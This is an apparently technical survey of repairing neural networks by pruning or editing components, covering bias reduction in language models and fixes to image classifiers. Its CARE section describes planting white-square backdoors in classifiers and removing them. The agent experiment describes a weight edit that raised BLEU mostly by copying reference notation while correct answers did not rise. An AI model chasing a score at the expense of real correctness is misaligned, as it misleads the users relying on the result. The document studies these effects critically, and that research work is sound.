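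The top masks from a single annealing run may differ by only one or two heads and share the same prediction error, so testing 40 of them may be little better than testing one. Taking masks from separate runs, or requiring them to differ by a minimum number of heads, makes the tests more useful. Chen and colleagues included a bonus for variety when choosing which programs to measure, which helped with one of the operations they tested but made no difference to most. The mask that tests best still needs a final test on held-out prompts.

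## Reducing social bias by removing or editing components

Removing the heads that Attention Pruning chose reduced gender bias by between 21% and 41% in all six language models that Dasu and colleagues tested. They compared Attention Pruning with four other ways to choose heads. FASP ranks heads by their individual effects. Two general pruning methods ignore bias; one removes the heads with the smallest weights, and the other removes those with the smallest gradients. The fourth method removes up to 20% of the heads at random and keeps the best result. Each cell of the table gives bias and then perplexity, and lower is better for both.

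| Model | Unedited | Attention Pruning | FASP | Smallest weights | Smallest gradients | Best random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.428 / 65.3 | 0.288 / 74.9 | 0.310 / 78.2 | 0.413 / 66.6 | 0.389 / 93.6 | 0.333 / 100.7 |
| GPT-2 | 0.402 / 43.6 | 0.255 / 52.1 | 0.270 / 58.1 | 0.369 / 47.2 | 0.382 / 45.2 | 0.292 / 56.3 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 0.399 / 35.6 | 0.241 / 41.9 | 0.221 / 47.2 | 0.193 / 5.2 million | 0.335 / 50.9 | 0.168 / 54 million |
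| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 0.435 / 17.4 | 0.285 / 18.5 | 0.339 / 19.4 | 0.384 / 51,667 | 0.393 / 17.6 | 0.406 / 17.4 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.446 / 11.7 | 0.264 / 13.2 | 0.288 / 13.2 | 0.441 / 12.8 | 0.370 / 13.3 | 0.379 / 14.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.400 / 6.8 | 0.316 / 7.2 | 0.342 / 6.8 | 0.474 / 7.8 | not tested | 0.377 / 9.5 |

Attention Pruning left less bias and had lower perplexity than FASP on DistilGPT-2, GPT-2, GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-J-6B, though the perplexity difference on GPT-J-6B was very small. On GPT-Neo-125M it had lower perplexity but left more bias, and on Llama-2-7B it left less bias but had higher perplexity.

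Some of these leads are small. On GPT-2, the two methods differ by 0.015, and both bias scores have a standard deviation of about 0.02 across three random seeds. The paper also gives two bias scores, 0.233 and 0.255, for what appears to be the same GPT-2 mask, since the perplexity is identical. The seeds only change how the model samples text, so rerunning the search or retraining the surrogate could add more variation.

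Attention Pruning's lead over FASP is clearest on GPT-Neo-1.3B, where it lowered bias by 34% and FASP by 22%. But in their own tests of FASP, Zayed and colleagues reported reductions of 39.5% and 34.7% for the two GPT-Neo models. Their bias formula is slightly different, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but FASP may have done unusually badly on the GPT-Neo models in this comparison. On the other five models, it did better in this comparison than in the original tests.

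Dasu and colleagues also tuned the two methods by different amounts. For FASP, they tried ten values for the share of heads to remove and kept the one with the lowest bias, regardless of perplexity. A smaller share might have given a lower perplexity, so the claim that Attention Pruning beats FASP on both bias and perplexity is weaker than the claim that it reduces bias more. For Attention Pruning, they adjusted the weight $\varepsilon$ and the limit on removals for individual models, and they don't say whether they used separate prompts for this.

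Dasu and colleagues think that Attention Pruning does better than FASP because it accounts for interactions between heads. This is plausible, but Attention Pruning also used far more data. On Llama-2-7B, it used about 27 times as many measured masks as FASP needs.

### Choosing the balance between bias and perplexity

The weight $\varepsilon$ sets how much extra perplexity the search will accept for a given fall in bias. Edit A is better than no edit if

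$$\varepsilon \times \text{fall in bias} > (1-\varepsilon) \times \text{rise in rescaled perplexity}.$$

If the perplexity cap is 60 and the highest bias score is 1, a fall of 0.01 in bias justifies a rise in perplexity of up to 0.26 at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, 0.6 at 0.5, 1.4 at 0.7, and 4.4 at 0.88. Dasu and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.5 for most models, but to 0.8 for GPT-2 and 0.88 for DistilGPT-2.

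When they varied $\varepsilon$ from 0.3 to 0.7 on four models, higher values mostly gave masks with lower bias and higher perplexity. They attribute the exceptions to randomness in the annealing, but errors in the surrogate could also cause them.

Varying $\varepsilon$ can miss reasonable compromises. For example, three masks might have a bias and rescaled perplexity of (0.40, 0.20), (0.33, 0.29) and (0.28, 0.32). At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, their weighted sums are 0.30, 0.31 and 0.30. The middle mask doesn't have the lowest sum at any $\varepsilon$, although neither of the others beats it on both measures. Someone who wants a bias below 0.35 and a rescaled perplexity below 0.30 needs this mask, and should search with explicit limits instead of a weighted sum.

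### Low bias scores from meaningless text

Two ruined versions of GPT-Neo-125M have the lowest bias scores in the comparison. As Dasu and colleagues acknowledge, meaningless text has low bias by default. It contains few hostile statements about any group.

Damage to the model alone doesn't explain Attention Pruning's results, though. On GPT-J-6B, removing the heads with the smallest gradients raised perplexity about as much as Attention Pruning did, but left a bias of 0.370 instead of 0.264. On DistilGPT-2, the gradient method raised perplexity more and still left more bias. GPT-Neo-1.3B's bias fell only from 0.435 to 0.384, even though its perplexity rose to 51,667.

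Even if perplexity rises only modestly, the edited model may not write normally about people. An edit could make the model's replies to conversational prompts repetitive or evasive without much effect on its predictions of encyclopaedia text. Checking the length, variety and relevance of the replies would help rule this out.

In a few GPT-2 continuations that Zayed and colleagues print, their edited model responds to a prompt that calls Native American parents "the worst" with text that has a toxicity of 0.39, and to a similar prompt about Guatemalans with text at 0.06. This gap of 0.33 is smaller than the 0.42 to 0.77 that other pruning methods leave on the same prompts, but it is still large. Zayed and colleagues nevertheless describe these toxicity levels as uniform in the caption.

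The classifier that rates toxicity can also be wrong, as Zayed and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their illustrations, a continuation in which the speaker promises not to say something stupid has a toxicity of 0.6. If the classifier reacts to particular words, including the names of some groups, an edit can improve the bias score by making the model use those words less often.

### Why other bias scores also fell

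Dasu and colleagues tested the masks they had chosen for gender on four other kinds of bias. All 24 scores fell. The table shows each fall as a percentage of the original score.

| Model | Gender | Race | Nationality | Sexual orientation | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 33% | 25% | 22% | 23% | 33% |
| GPT-2 | 37% | 31% | 28% | 19% | 57% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 40% | 26% | 29% | 38% | 39% |
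| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 34% | 19% | 11% | 34% | 38% |
| GPT-J-6B | 41% | 26% | 22% | 23% | 65% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21% | 16% | 14% | 20% | 42% |

The large percentages for age are small changes in absolute terms. For example, the 65% fall on GPT-J-6B is from 0.069 to 0.024.

The repair for gender didn't make the other four scores worse, but the models may not treat groups more equally, because a general fall in toxicity would produce similar results. If an edit multiplies every subgroup's toxicity by the same factor, it multiplies every bias score by that factor too. In the earlier example with subgroup toxicities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45, an edit that reduces each by a quarter lowers the bias score from 0.40 to 0.30, but the model's text about the third subgroup is still 4.5 times as toxic as its text about the first.

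*FORGE* (2026) introduces a method that edits weights instead of removing heads, and compares it with Attention Pruning on GPT-2, where Attention Pruning lowered bias by 73.9% and toxicity by 66.0%. If both figures come from the same prompts, bias relative to toxicity fell by only about 23%, so most of the improvement in the bias score came from the model becoming less toxic. The fall in bias is also about twice the 37% that Dasu and colleagues found, which suggests that the mask or the measurement was different.

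A less toxic model is a benefit, including for the groups that the original model treated worst, but anyone who wants this could minimise average toxicity directly. Dasu and colleagues report only the combined score. Reporting each subgroup's toxicity before and after the edit would show how much of the improvement comes from smaller differences between groups rather than lower toxicity overall.

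A general fall in toxicity doesn't fully explain the reductions in bias. Zayed and colleagues compared heads' effects on five kinds of bias in DistilGPT-2, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-125M. Heads that contributed to gender bias also tended to contribute to bias about race, nationality and sexual orientation, and one head in GPT-2 was among the most influential for all five kinds. Religion was the exception, with correlations close to zero or slightly negative in some models. When they removed heads from DistilGPT-2 to reduce gender bias, religious bias rose slightly, whereas a proportional reduction in all toxicity would have lowered it too.

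Dasu and colleagues measured age instead of religion, so their results leave out the one kind of bias that FASP had made worse.

Evidence from other methods also suggests that such side effects are common. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested several techniques and found that reducing one kind of bias could reduce or increase others. Religious bias was especially hard to separate from other kinds. These results don't contradict the table above, because they measure changes in stereotypes, and a model can produce less toxic text while remaining biased toward stereotypes.

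A repair may also fail to carry over to a new setting, even for the same kind of bias. *Breaking Down Bias* (2025) removed heads and neurons to reduce racial bias, and found that removing neurons worked better. The average bias fell almost to zero when the test examples came from the same context as the selection data, but bias fell by only about 40% when the removals were chosen using financial decisions and tested on commercial transactions. HolisticBias uses the same 26 sentence templates throughout, so testing on held-out prompts from it can't reveal this problem.

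### Removing part of a head's output

Zeroing a head removes everything it does, including work that has nothing to do with bias. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, proposes a more selective edit called ROBIN. It starts from 1,584 pairs of sentences from WinoBias, a dataset about occupations and gender, in which the two sentences differ only in their pronouns. ROBIN then takes three steps:

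1. It ranks heads by how strongly the model's loss on these sentences responds to each head's attention weights.
2. For each of the top 20 heads, it records how the head's output changes when the pronoun changes, and finds the four directions that account for most of the change.
3. Whenever the model runs, it subtracts the part of the head's output that lies along those directions.

If the rows of $V$ are the four directions and $x$ is the head's output, the edited output is

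$$x' = x - V^\top V x.$$

If a head outputs $(2, 5)$ for "he" and $(-2, 5)$ for "she", the two outputs differ only in the first dimension. Removing that direction gives $(0, 5)$ for both pronouns, which preserves what the outputs have in common, whereas zeroing the whole output gives $(0, 0)$. In GPT-2, a head's output has 64 dimensions, and ROBIN leaves 60 of them unchanged.

The measure of bias is the average difference, in percentage points, between the probabilities that the model gives to the original and the swapped pronouns. The table shows this difference followed by perplexity. For the two BERT models, perplexity measures how well they predict hidden words, so it isn't comparable with perplexity for the GPT-2 models.

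| Model | Unedited | Top 20 heads zeroed | ROBIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 10.8 / 13.6 | 2.2 / 25.2 | 2.5 / 14.5 |
| BERT | 46.0 / 12.1 | 20.7 / 13.4 | 19.1 / 12.0 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.7 / 126.2 | 4.5 / 311.9 | 7.0 / 135.3 |
| GPT-2 | 15.3 / 71.4 | 10.5 / 96.3 | 9.8 / 75.6 |

ROBIN preserved general ability much better than zeroing on all four models, and its effect on the gap was similar or somewhat weaker. The zeroed heads came from a slightly different ranking, but the rankings shared at least 15 of their top 20 heads, so the type of edit probably explains most of the difference. The extra calculation made the models 7% to 11% slower.

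The evidence that ROBIN makes models fairer is much weaker. Jahan used WinoBias to rank the heads, find the directions and test the result, so the gap may have fallen partly because the edit was fitted to those sentences. StereoSet, a separate test, measures how often a model prefers a stereotype to its opposite, with 50% meaning no preference. After the edit, this share rose slightly on all four models, from 60.2% to 61.7% on GPT-2, for example. The increases are small enough to be noise, but there is no sign that the improvement carries over to StereoSet.

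The pronoun gap has a version of the meaningless-text problem, because it can shrink without the model becoming less biased. If a model gives probabilities of 0.40 to "he" and 0.20 to "she", the gap is 20 points. An edit that halves both probabilities also halves the gap, even though "he" is still twice as likely as "she". In a sentence about someone whose gender is already clear, a good model should have a large gap.

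ROBIN ranks heads and doesn't search over sets of heads, but a search could easily use the same masks, with each 1 meaning that a head's bias directions are removed instead of the whole head. If removing only those directions does less damage per head, the search could also edit more heads before perplexity becomes unacceptable.

### Choosing neurons with contrasting prompts

*Fairness Pruning* (Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López, 2026) finds neurons using pairs of prompts that are identical except for one word about a person, such as "Christian" or "Muslim". The method measures how much each neuron's average activation changes between the two prompts, then averages the size of that change over all the pairs. Between 1 and 40 of the neurons with the largest changes are then set to zero. This is also a ranking method, and it needs only 70 prompt pairs in English and 100 in Spanish.

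They tested it on newer models (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and the bilingual Salamandra-2B) using BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. BBQ's ambiguous questions don't give enough information to choose between two people, so the right answer is that one can't tell. Its clear questions include the missing information. A positive bias score means the model's wrong answers favour the stereotype. The table shows the scores for religion in English.

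| Model | Neurons zeroed | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

Zeroing more neurons sometimes reversed the effect, probably because the ranking measures the size of a neuron's response and not its direction, according to Martra and colleagues. A neuron that responds strongly to the word "Muslim" may push the model towards a stereotype or away from it, and the method zeroes both kinds. In another experiment, zeroing five neurons made the smaller Llama model's continuation about a police officer and a Black man less violent, but introduced racial hostility into its continuation about a Latino family.

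Some of the variation may also be noise. All the ambiguous scores in the table are multiples of 1/600, which suggests they come from 600 questions. If so, the fall from 5.33% to 3.67% is a net change of ten answers. The fall of 4.5 points on the larger Llama model is a net change of 27, which is better evidence that these neurons matter.

In one experiment, an edit aimed at one kind of bias also affected another. On Salamandra-2B in Spanish, the ambiguous score for religion was −9.72%, so the model's errors already leaned against the stereotype. Zeroing five neurons chosen for age moved the religion score to −14.81%, further from zero.

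Across four edits to Llama-3.2-1B, the model kept an average of 99.49% of its original performance on five tests of general ability. Martra and colleagues conclude that bias and general ability depend on separate circuits. This conclusion is too strong, because zeroing at most 20 of 131,072 neurons might do little damage wherever they are. A comparison with randomly chosen neurons would help, but the researchers didn't make one. They also didn't test general ability after the 40-neuron edits.

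### Finding stereotypes without removing them

*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) shows that a successful search for the location of bias can be misleading. The study trained a classifier to tell stereotypical StereoSet sentences from their opposites using only the outputs of the attention heads in GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. The classifier was right 73% of the time for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama.

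D'Souza then estimated how much each head contributed to the classifier's accuracy, averaging over many combinations of heads, and did the same for individual numbers (which the study calls neurons) within the most important heads. Removing the top 5% of these from the classifier's input reduced it to guessing. But zeroing about 400 of them in the language models barely changed the models' preferences:

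| Model | Stereotype preferred, before | After | Language score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 55.97% | 55.85% | 90.78 | 90.66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.22% | 57.68% | 91.14 | 90.97 |

The language score is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks a meaningful sentence above an unrelated one. The edit hardly changed this score, so it was harmless but also nearly useless.

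The classifier shows where information about stereotypes is available, not necessarily where the model uses it. A classifier for GPT-2 did just as well (73%) using only the vectors for the input words, before any attention head had run. This makes sense because the sentences contain different words, such as "dirty" and "clean". D'Souza also suggests that many parts of the model carry the same information, so the others can compensate when a few are removed.

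A separate experiment on GPT-2 looked for single neurons that respond much more to stereotypes than to other sentences. The largest ratio was above 700,000, but a ratio can be this large just because the activation in the denominator is close to zero. Zeroing the top 100 neurons of each type one at a time changed the probability of stereotypes by 0.03% or less on average, and 41% to 51% of the removals made stereotypes more likely.

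Neither experiment searched for a set of components that reduces the model's own bias. The second experiment used combinations only to explain the classifier. The failure is therefore evidence against choosing components with a classifier, but weaker evidence against methods such as Attention Pruning that measure the behaviour they are meant to change.

### Newer models and other measures of bias

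The strongest results for removing heads come from models that are now several years old. Llama-2-7B, from 2023, is the newest of the six models and had the smallest percentage fall in gender bias under both Attention Pruning and FASP. With so few models, it isn't clear whether size, age or something else explains the smaller fall.

There appears to be no published replication of Attention Pruning on a newer model. *FORGE* compares Attention Pruning with its own method, but on GPT-2. The *FORGE* method lowered bias by 94.1% and raised perplexity by 3.1%, while Attention Pruning lowered bias by 73.9% and raised perplexity by 19.2%. This supports the idea that smaller changes within components can work better than removing them, although the evidence comes from the developers of the competing method.

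Chat models may be harder to repair this way. Developers train them to avoid hostile replies, so their toxicity scores may already be close to zero for every group. Any remaining bias is more likely to appear in other forms, such as different advice or different assumptions about people's jobs. A search would need an objective that measures those forms.

Dasu and colleagues tested only English prompts and one measure of bias, and they say it is unknown whether their method works for other models and measures. The Spanish results in *Fairness Pruning* suggest that components chosen for one language may not suit another. In the two Llama models, the top 1% of neurons for English and the top 1% for Spanish overlapped by only 0.13 to 0.20, where 1 means identical sets.

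A better test would measure many kinds of bias in newer models before and after the same repair. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) does this for models trained to remove gender bias, covering nine attributes in Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The same design would work for edits that remove attention heads.

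## Repairing other faults

A search over components can target any fault that one can measure, not just social bias. The steps are still to find the components most likely to cause the fault, search for an edit to them, and check what else the edit changes. Engineers already repaired ordinary software this way, using tools that pick out lines of code likely to contain the bug, try many patches, and keep one that fixes a failing test without breaking the tests that already passed.

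A repaired network should pass three tests:

1. The fault shrinks on inputs that the search never used.
2. Unrelated behaviour stays the same.
3. The fault doesn't return when someone trains the model further.

### Arachne: new values for a few weights

In *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) applied this approach to image classifiers with a tool called Arachne. It starts from one or more images that the network misclassifies and 200 that it classifies correctly. It searches only the weights that lead into the final layer, on the assumption that changing earlier layers would disturb more of the network's behaviour.

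Arachne gives each of these weights two scores. One is the gradient of the loss on the failing inputs, which measures how strongly the loss responds to a small change in the weight. The other is the weight multiplied by the activation it acts on, which measures how much the weight contributes to the output. Arachne keeps the weights with the largest gradients, 20 per failing input, then drops any weight that scores lower than another on both. With five failing inputs, this leaves four to six weights on average.

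A particle swarm then searches for new values for these weights. Each particle is a list of values, so the swarm works with continuous quantities and needs no adaptation to masks. It maximises

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{N_{\text{patched}}+1}{\text{Loss}(I_{\text{neg}})+1} + \frac{N_{\text{intact}}+1}{\text{Loss}(I_{\text{pos}})+1},$$

where $I_{\text{neg}}$ contains the failing inputs, $I_{\text{pos}}$ contains the 200 correct ones, $N_{\text{patched}}$ is the number of failing inputs that the network now gets right, and $N_{\text{intact}}$ is the number of correct inputs that it still gets right.

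This formula strongly favours preserving existing behaviour. With five failing inputs, the first term cannot exceed 6. If the loss on the correct inputs rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the second term falls by 15, even if every answer stays the same.

Sohn and colleagues mostly tested Arachne on networks deliberately trained too briefly. Given a single misclassified image, Arachne corrected it in 20% to 63% of runs, depending on the dataset. In a simpler version that changed only one weight, picking the weight with the largest gradient corrected the image in 23% and 33% of runs on two of the datasets, while picking it at random never worked, so the gradient score helps.

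On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network's most common error was classifying cats as dogs. A repair based on five of these misclassified images reduced this error by 27.5% on the training images and by 21.3% on the test images, so most of the improvement carried over to new inputs. However, the repaired network misclassified more dogs.

### Arachne compared with retraining

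Sohn and colleagues also retrained the networks on the same failing and correct inputs. The table shows the average effect on 10,000 test images for the cat error and for the most common error on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. In the Fashion-MNIST error, the network mistook shirts for T-shirts.

| Repair | Cats or shirts corrected | All images corrected | All images broken | Net change |
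|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats: Arachne | 90 | 106 | 98 | +8 |
| Cats: retraining | 200 | 549 | 452 | +97 |
| Shirts: Arachne | 38 | 67 | 89 | −22 |
| Shirts: retraining | 57 | 141 | 122 | +19 |

Sohn and colleagues conclude that Arachne's repairs are more focused than retraining. Arachne did change far fewer answers, and it almost never broke any of the 200 correct inputs it was protecting. But retraining corrected more of the targeted images and broke fewer images for each one it corrected. The experiment favoured retraining, however, because the networks' original training had stopped early, leaving easy improvements to make, and because the researchers used accuracy on the test images to decide when to stop retraining.

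On a fully trained CIFAR-10 network, Sohn and colleagues gave Arachne 20 misclassified images one after another. It corrected 15 of them, but accuracy on 5,000 separate validation images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, a net loss of about 115 correct answers. They present Arachne as a temporary fix until proper retraining is possible, which seems right given the drop in accuracy.

### CARE: ranking neurons by their causal effect

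Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, extended the approach to neurons throughout a network. Their tool, CARE, holds one hidden neuron at a fixed value $\beta$, runs many inputs, and averages a measure $y$ of the unwanted behaviour:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid do(x=\beta)\,]$$

The $do$ means that the researchers set the neuron's value instead of observing it. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that makes a network give an attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain trigger appears. When repairing a backdoor, $y$ is the network's score for that answer. CARE repeats this for every neuron it considers and selects up to 10% of them for repair.

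This ranking tests neurons one at a time, so it can miss those that matter only in combination. But a particle swarm then adjusts the weights of all the selected neurons together, which lets the search account for interactions among them. It starts from the original weights and minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{unwanted behaviour} + \alpha\cdot(1-\text{accuracy}).$$

At $\alpha = 0.8$, the search accepts a loss of one percentage point in accuracy only if the unwanted behaviour falls by more than four points. Unlike Arachne's formula, this one doesn't give special protection to inputs the network already gets right, so an edit that breaks ten correct answers and fixes ten wrong ones isn't penalised.

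CARE also reduced social bias in small classifiers, but its results were clearest for other faults, such as backdoors. Sun and colleagues planted backdoors in three image classifiers by adding a small white square to some training images. CARE's repairs reduced the attack's success rate from over 98% to below 1% and changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Each repair took eight to nine minutes on an ordinary dual-core computer.

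Choosing the right neurons mattered a lot here. With the same search, editing neurons chosen by gradient reduced the success rate by 27% on average, while editing random neurons reduced it by 6%.

However, Sun and colleagues didn't test the backdoor repairs on held-out images. They reported the attack's final success rate on the same test images that the search had used to measure it. They also assumed that the repairer doesn't know the trigger, so they measured success with a trigger reconstructed by another method. The repaired networks might still respond to the original white square.

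Sun and colleagues also repaired three small networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each of which broke a safety rule on some inputs. On 10,000 inputs that had caused violations, the repairs reduced the violation rate to between 0% and 0.65%. On another 10,000 inputs, which the networks had handled correctly, the repairs caused no violations. This is strong evidence that the edits were selective, but a rate of 0.65% may still be too high for a system that has to follow the rule every time.

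CARE did better than other weight-editing tools in these experiments, but Sun and colleagues didn't compare it with retraining on the same examples.

### Ablating components chosen by COAR

Shah and colleagues repaired larger image classifiers using COAR, their linear surrogate, and only switched components off. COAR gives component $i$ a score $w_i$ for each example, which estimates how much the component helps the network give the right answer. The researchers compare the average score on the examples they want to fix, $S_T$, with the average on ordinary reference examples, $S_R$:

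$$\tau_i = \frac{\mu_i(S_T)-\mu_i(S_R)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2(S_T)/|S_T| + \sigma_i^2(S_R)/|S_R|}}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of the scores, and $|S|$ is the number of examples. Suppose a component has an average score of −0.3 on 20 target examples and 0 on 20 reference examples, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. Its $\tau$ is about −4.7. Shah and colleagues remove the components with the lowest $\tau$, so this one is a good candidate for removal.

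| Fault | Components removed | Accuracy on the target | Accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image of a pen classified as a keyboard | 3 of 22,720 | wrong → right | almost unchanged |
| Waterbirds: weakest subgroup | 210 of 22,720 | 64% → 83% | average unchanged |
| CelebA: weakest subgroup | 26 of 22,720 | 47% → 85% | 5% drop in overall accuracy |
| Planted backdoor | 25 of 2,306 | 37% → 84% | changed by at most 1% |
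| Misleading text added to images | 300 of 82,944 | 51% → 89% | unchanged on images without text |

Waterbirds and CelebA are collections of bird and celebrity photographs. Networks trained on either can learn shortcuts that fail for subgroups with few training images. The CelebA edit raised average accuracy across subgroups from 84% to 90% but lowered accuracy across all test images, so a single accuracy figure isn't enough to judge it.

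The repair for misleading text has the best evidence that it generalises. CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, can classify a household object as a taxi if someone puts the word "taxi" on it. Shah and colleagues chose the components to edit using 15 pairs of images, with digitally added text on one image in each pair. The edit still raised accuracy from 54% to 86% on held-out photographs of objects with real written labels.

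Fixing individual errors is much less attractive. Shah and colleagues found an edit for every misclassified image in ImageNet's validation set, but the median edit reduced overall accuracy by up to 0.2%. If that means percentage points, correcting one of the 50,000 validation images could make the model misclassify about 100 others.

These edits need few examples but a lot of computation, because COAR must first test many masks. Shah and colleagues say the subgroup improvements are comparable to those from specialised training methods. They don't compare the edits with fine-tuning on the same few examples, and they acknowledge that removing components is probably not the most effective way to edit a model.

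### From image classifiers to language models

Language models can have faults that no classifier has, such as stating something false or getting stuck in a loop. For factual mistakes, the best-known methods change weights without searching over masks. One of them, ROME, finds the internal states on which a fact depends by adding noise to the model and restoring its states one at a time, then changes a single weight matrix to replace the fact. But Shah and colleagues note that other researchers found that knowing where a model stores a fact doesn't necessarily help in editing it. Locating a fault and choosing the best edit may therefore be separate problems.

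*Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) describes two more recent repairs. A 2025 method called SPRINT improved mathematical reasoning by removing individual attention heads. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), a large language model examined the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often got stuck in loops while reasoning, and changed 131,072 of them, about 0.016%. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The final test used separate problems, but the experiment had no comparison with random edits of the same size.

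### An agent that chooses the edits

Koltcov and colleagues added such comparisons in their own experiment. They gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, acting as an agent that could write and run code, full access to the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. The agent could analyse 495 differential equations freely and run up to 50 evaluations on another 150. Its repair task was to improve Qwen's answers to second-order equations by changing at most 131,072 weights, without worsening its answers to two other types of equation.

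The objective was BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how closely an answer's text matches a reference answer. Three independent runs found quite different edits. One changed the outgoing weights of 64 neurons in two middle layers, another changed 85 neurons in the last layer, and the third changed only the 3,072 weights that represent two tokens. Each run needed two or three of its 50 evaluations, although this count excludes the agent's own analysis.

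Koltcov and colleagues checked these choices in several ways:

- They tested the edits on 248 and then 450 equations that the agent had never seen. BLEU on second-order equations rose by 24% to 32% on the smaller set.
- They tried random edits of the same size in the same places, which changed BLEU by less than 0.009.
- They asked the unedited model to write in the reference style, which didn't raise BLEU.
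- They substituted the answers into the equations to see whether they were correct, and kept the results from the agent.

On the smaller set, the edited models solved 76% to 83% of second-order equations correctly, compared with 81% for the original. The edits mainly made the model type formulas the way the reference answers did, for example with braces around subscripts, so a higher BLEU score did not necessarily mean more correct answers. When the researchers made one edit 1.5 times as strong, BLEU remained above its original value, but the share of correct answers fell from 88% to 40%.

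The agent did its assigned task, which was to raise BLEU. The result shows that a search can succeed on its objective, including on held-out inputs, without achieving what its users care about.

### Classifying emotions

A better objective led to a more useful repair. Koltcov and colleagues used the agent to improve the same model at sorting short comments into seven emotional categories. The objective was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores across categories.

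| Version | First hidden set | Second hidden set |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.100 | 0.175 |
| Edit that only makes the model answer with a valid category | 0.101 | not tested |
| Random edit of the same form | 0.103 | not tested |
| The agent's three edits | 0.396 to 0.451 | 0.455 to 0.476 |
| Standard classifier written into weights the agent had chosen | 0.424 | 0.464 |

The improvement is large and consistent across runs. But two of the agent's edits worked by fitting a simple classifier to the model's internal state and writing it into the weights for the seven category names. A standard statistical procedure did about as well once it was given the weights to use. The agent's main contribution was therefore finding where to edit, and Koltcov and colleagues didn't test whether an ordinary search could have found the same place.

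They had ruled out full fine-tuning, and they didn't compare the result with a small fine-tuning run on the same 2,100 labelled comments. They also report no tests of the emotion-edited models on other tasks, although raising the scores of seven common words could easily affect other text.

### Pruning by the same agent

The agent also removed as many feed-forward neurons as it could while keeping BLEU within 0.01 of its original value for each type of equation. Its three masks removed 12.5%, 15% and 22% of the neurons. Pruning by standard scores failed this requirement even at 5%, but it had to remove the same share of neurons from every layer, while the agent could choose each layer's share.

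The two smaller masks passed on both hidden sets, even though each contained more than 30,000 neurons and they shared only 86. The largest mask failed narrowly on one set, where it also reduced the share of correct second-order solutions from 81% to 68%.

On the emotion task, the agent's masks removed 14%, 21% and 55% of the neurons. A search over ordinary pruning settings, with the same limit on evaluations, removed 16%. The 55% mask failed on the second hidden set. The requirement covered only how the model ranked the seven categories, so another problem went unnoticed. After two of the agent's edits, the model named a valid category in only 2% to 7% of its answers, down from 39%.

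### Which repairs pass the three tests

| Repair | Fault on held-out inputs | Unrelated behaviour | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arachne | smaller | some damage, which accumulates over repeated repairs | not tested |
| CARE, backdoors | no separate test | accuracy nearly unchanged | not tested |
| COAR, misleading text | much smaller, including for real labels | accuracy on ordinary images unchanged | not tested |
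| Agent, equations | notation closer to references, but no more correct answers | other equation types roughly unchanged or better | not tested |
| Agent, emotions | much smaller | not reported | not tested |

Whether a repair survives further training probably depends on the edit and the new data. If an edit sets all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights to zero, as the agent's pruning masks do, the neuron usually gets no gradient, so ordinary training leaves it off. If only its outgoing weights are zero, training can restore them. Edits like Arachne's and CARE's give weights new values, which training can change again.

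Even if a removed component stays off, the remaining ones may learn to produce the same fault. In model compression, developers retrain after removing layers because the remaining parts can recover lost abilities. Retraining could also bring back an unwanted behaviour if the new data reinforces it. A backdoor, for example, is likely to return if the data still pairs the trigger with the attacker's chosen answer.

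A direct test would fine-tune the repaired model on new data and measure the fault at regular intervals. The original model should get the same training for comparison, because the new data might make the fault larger or smaller even without a repair.
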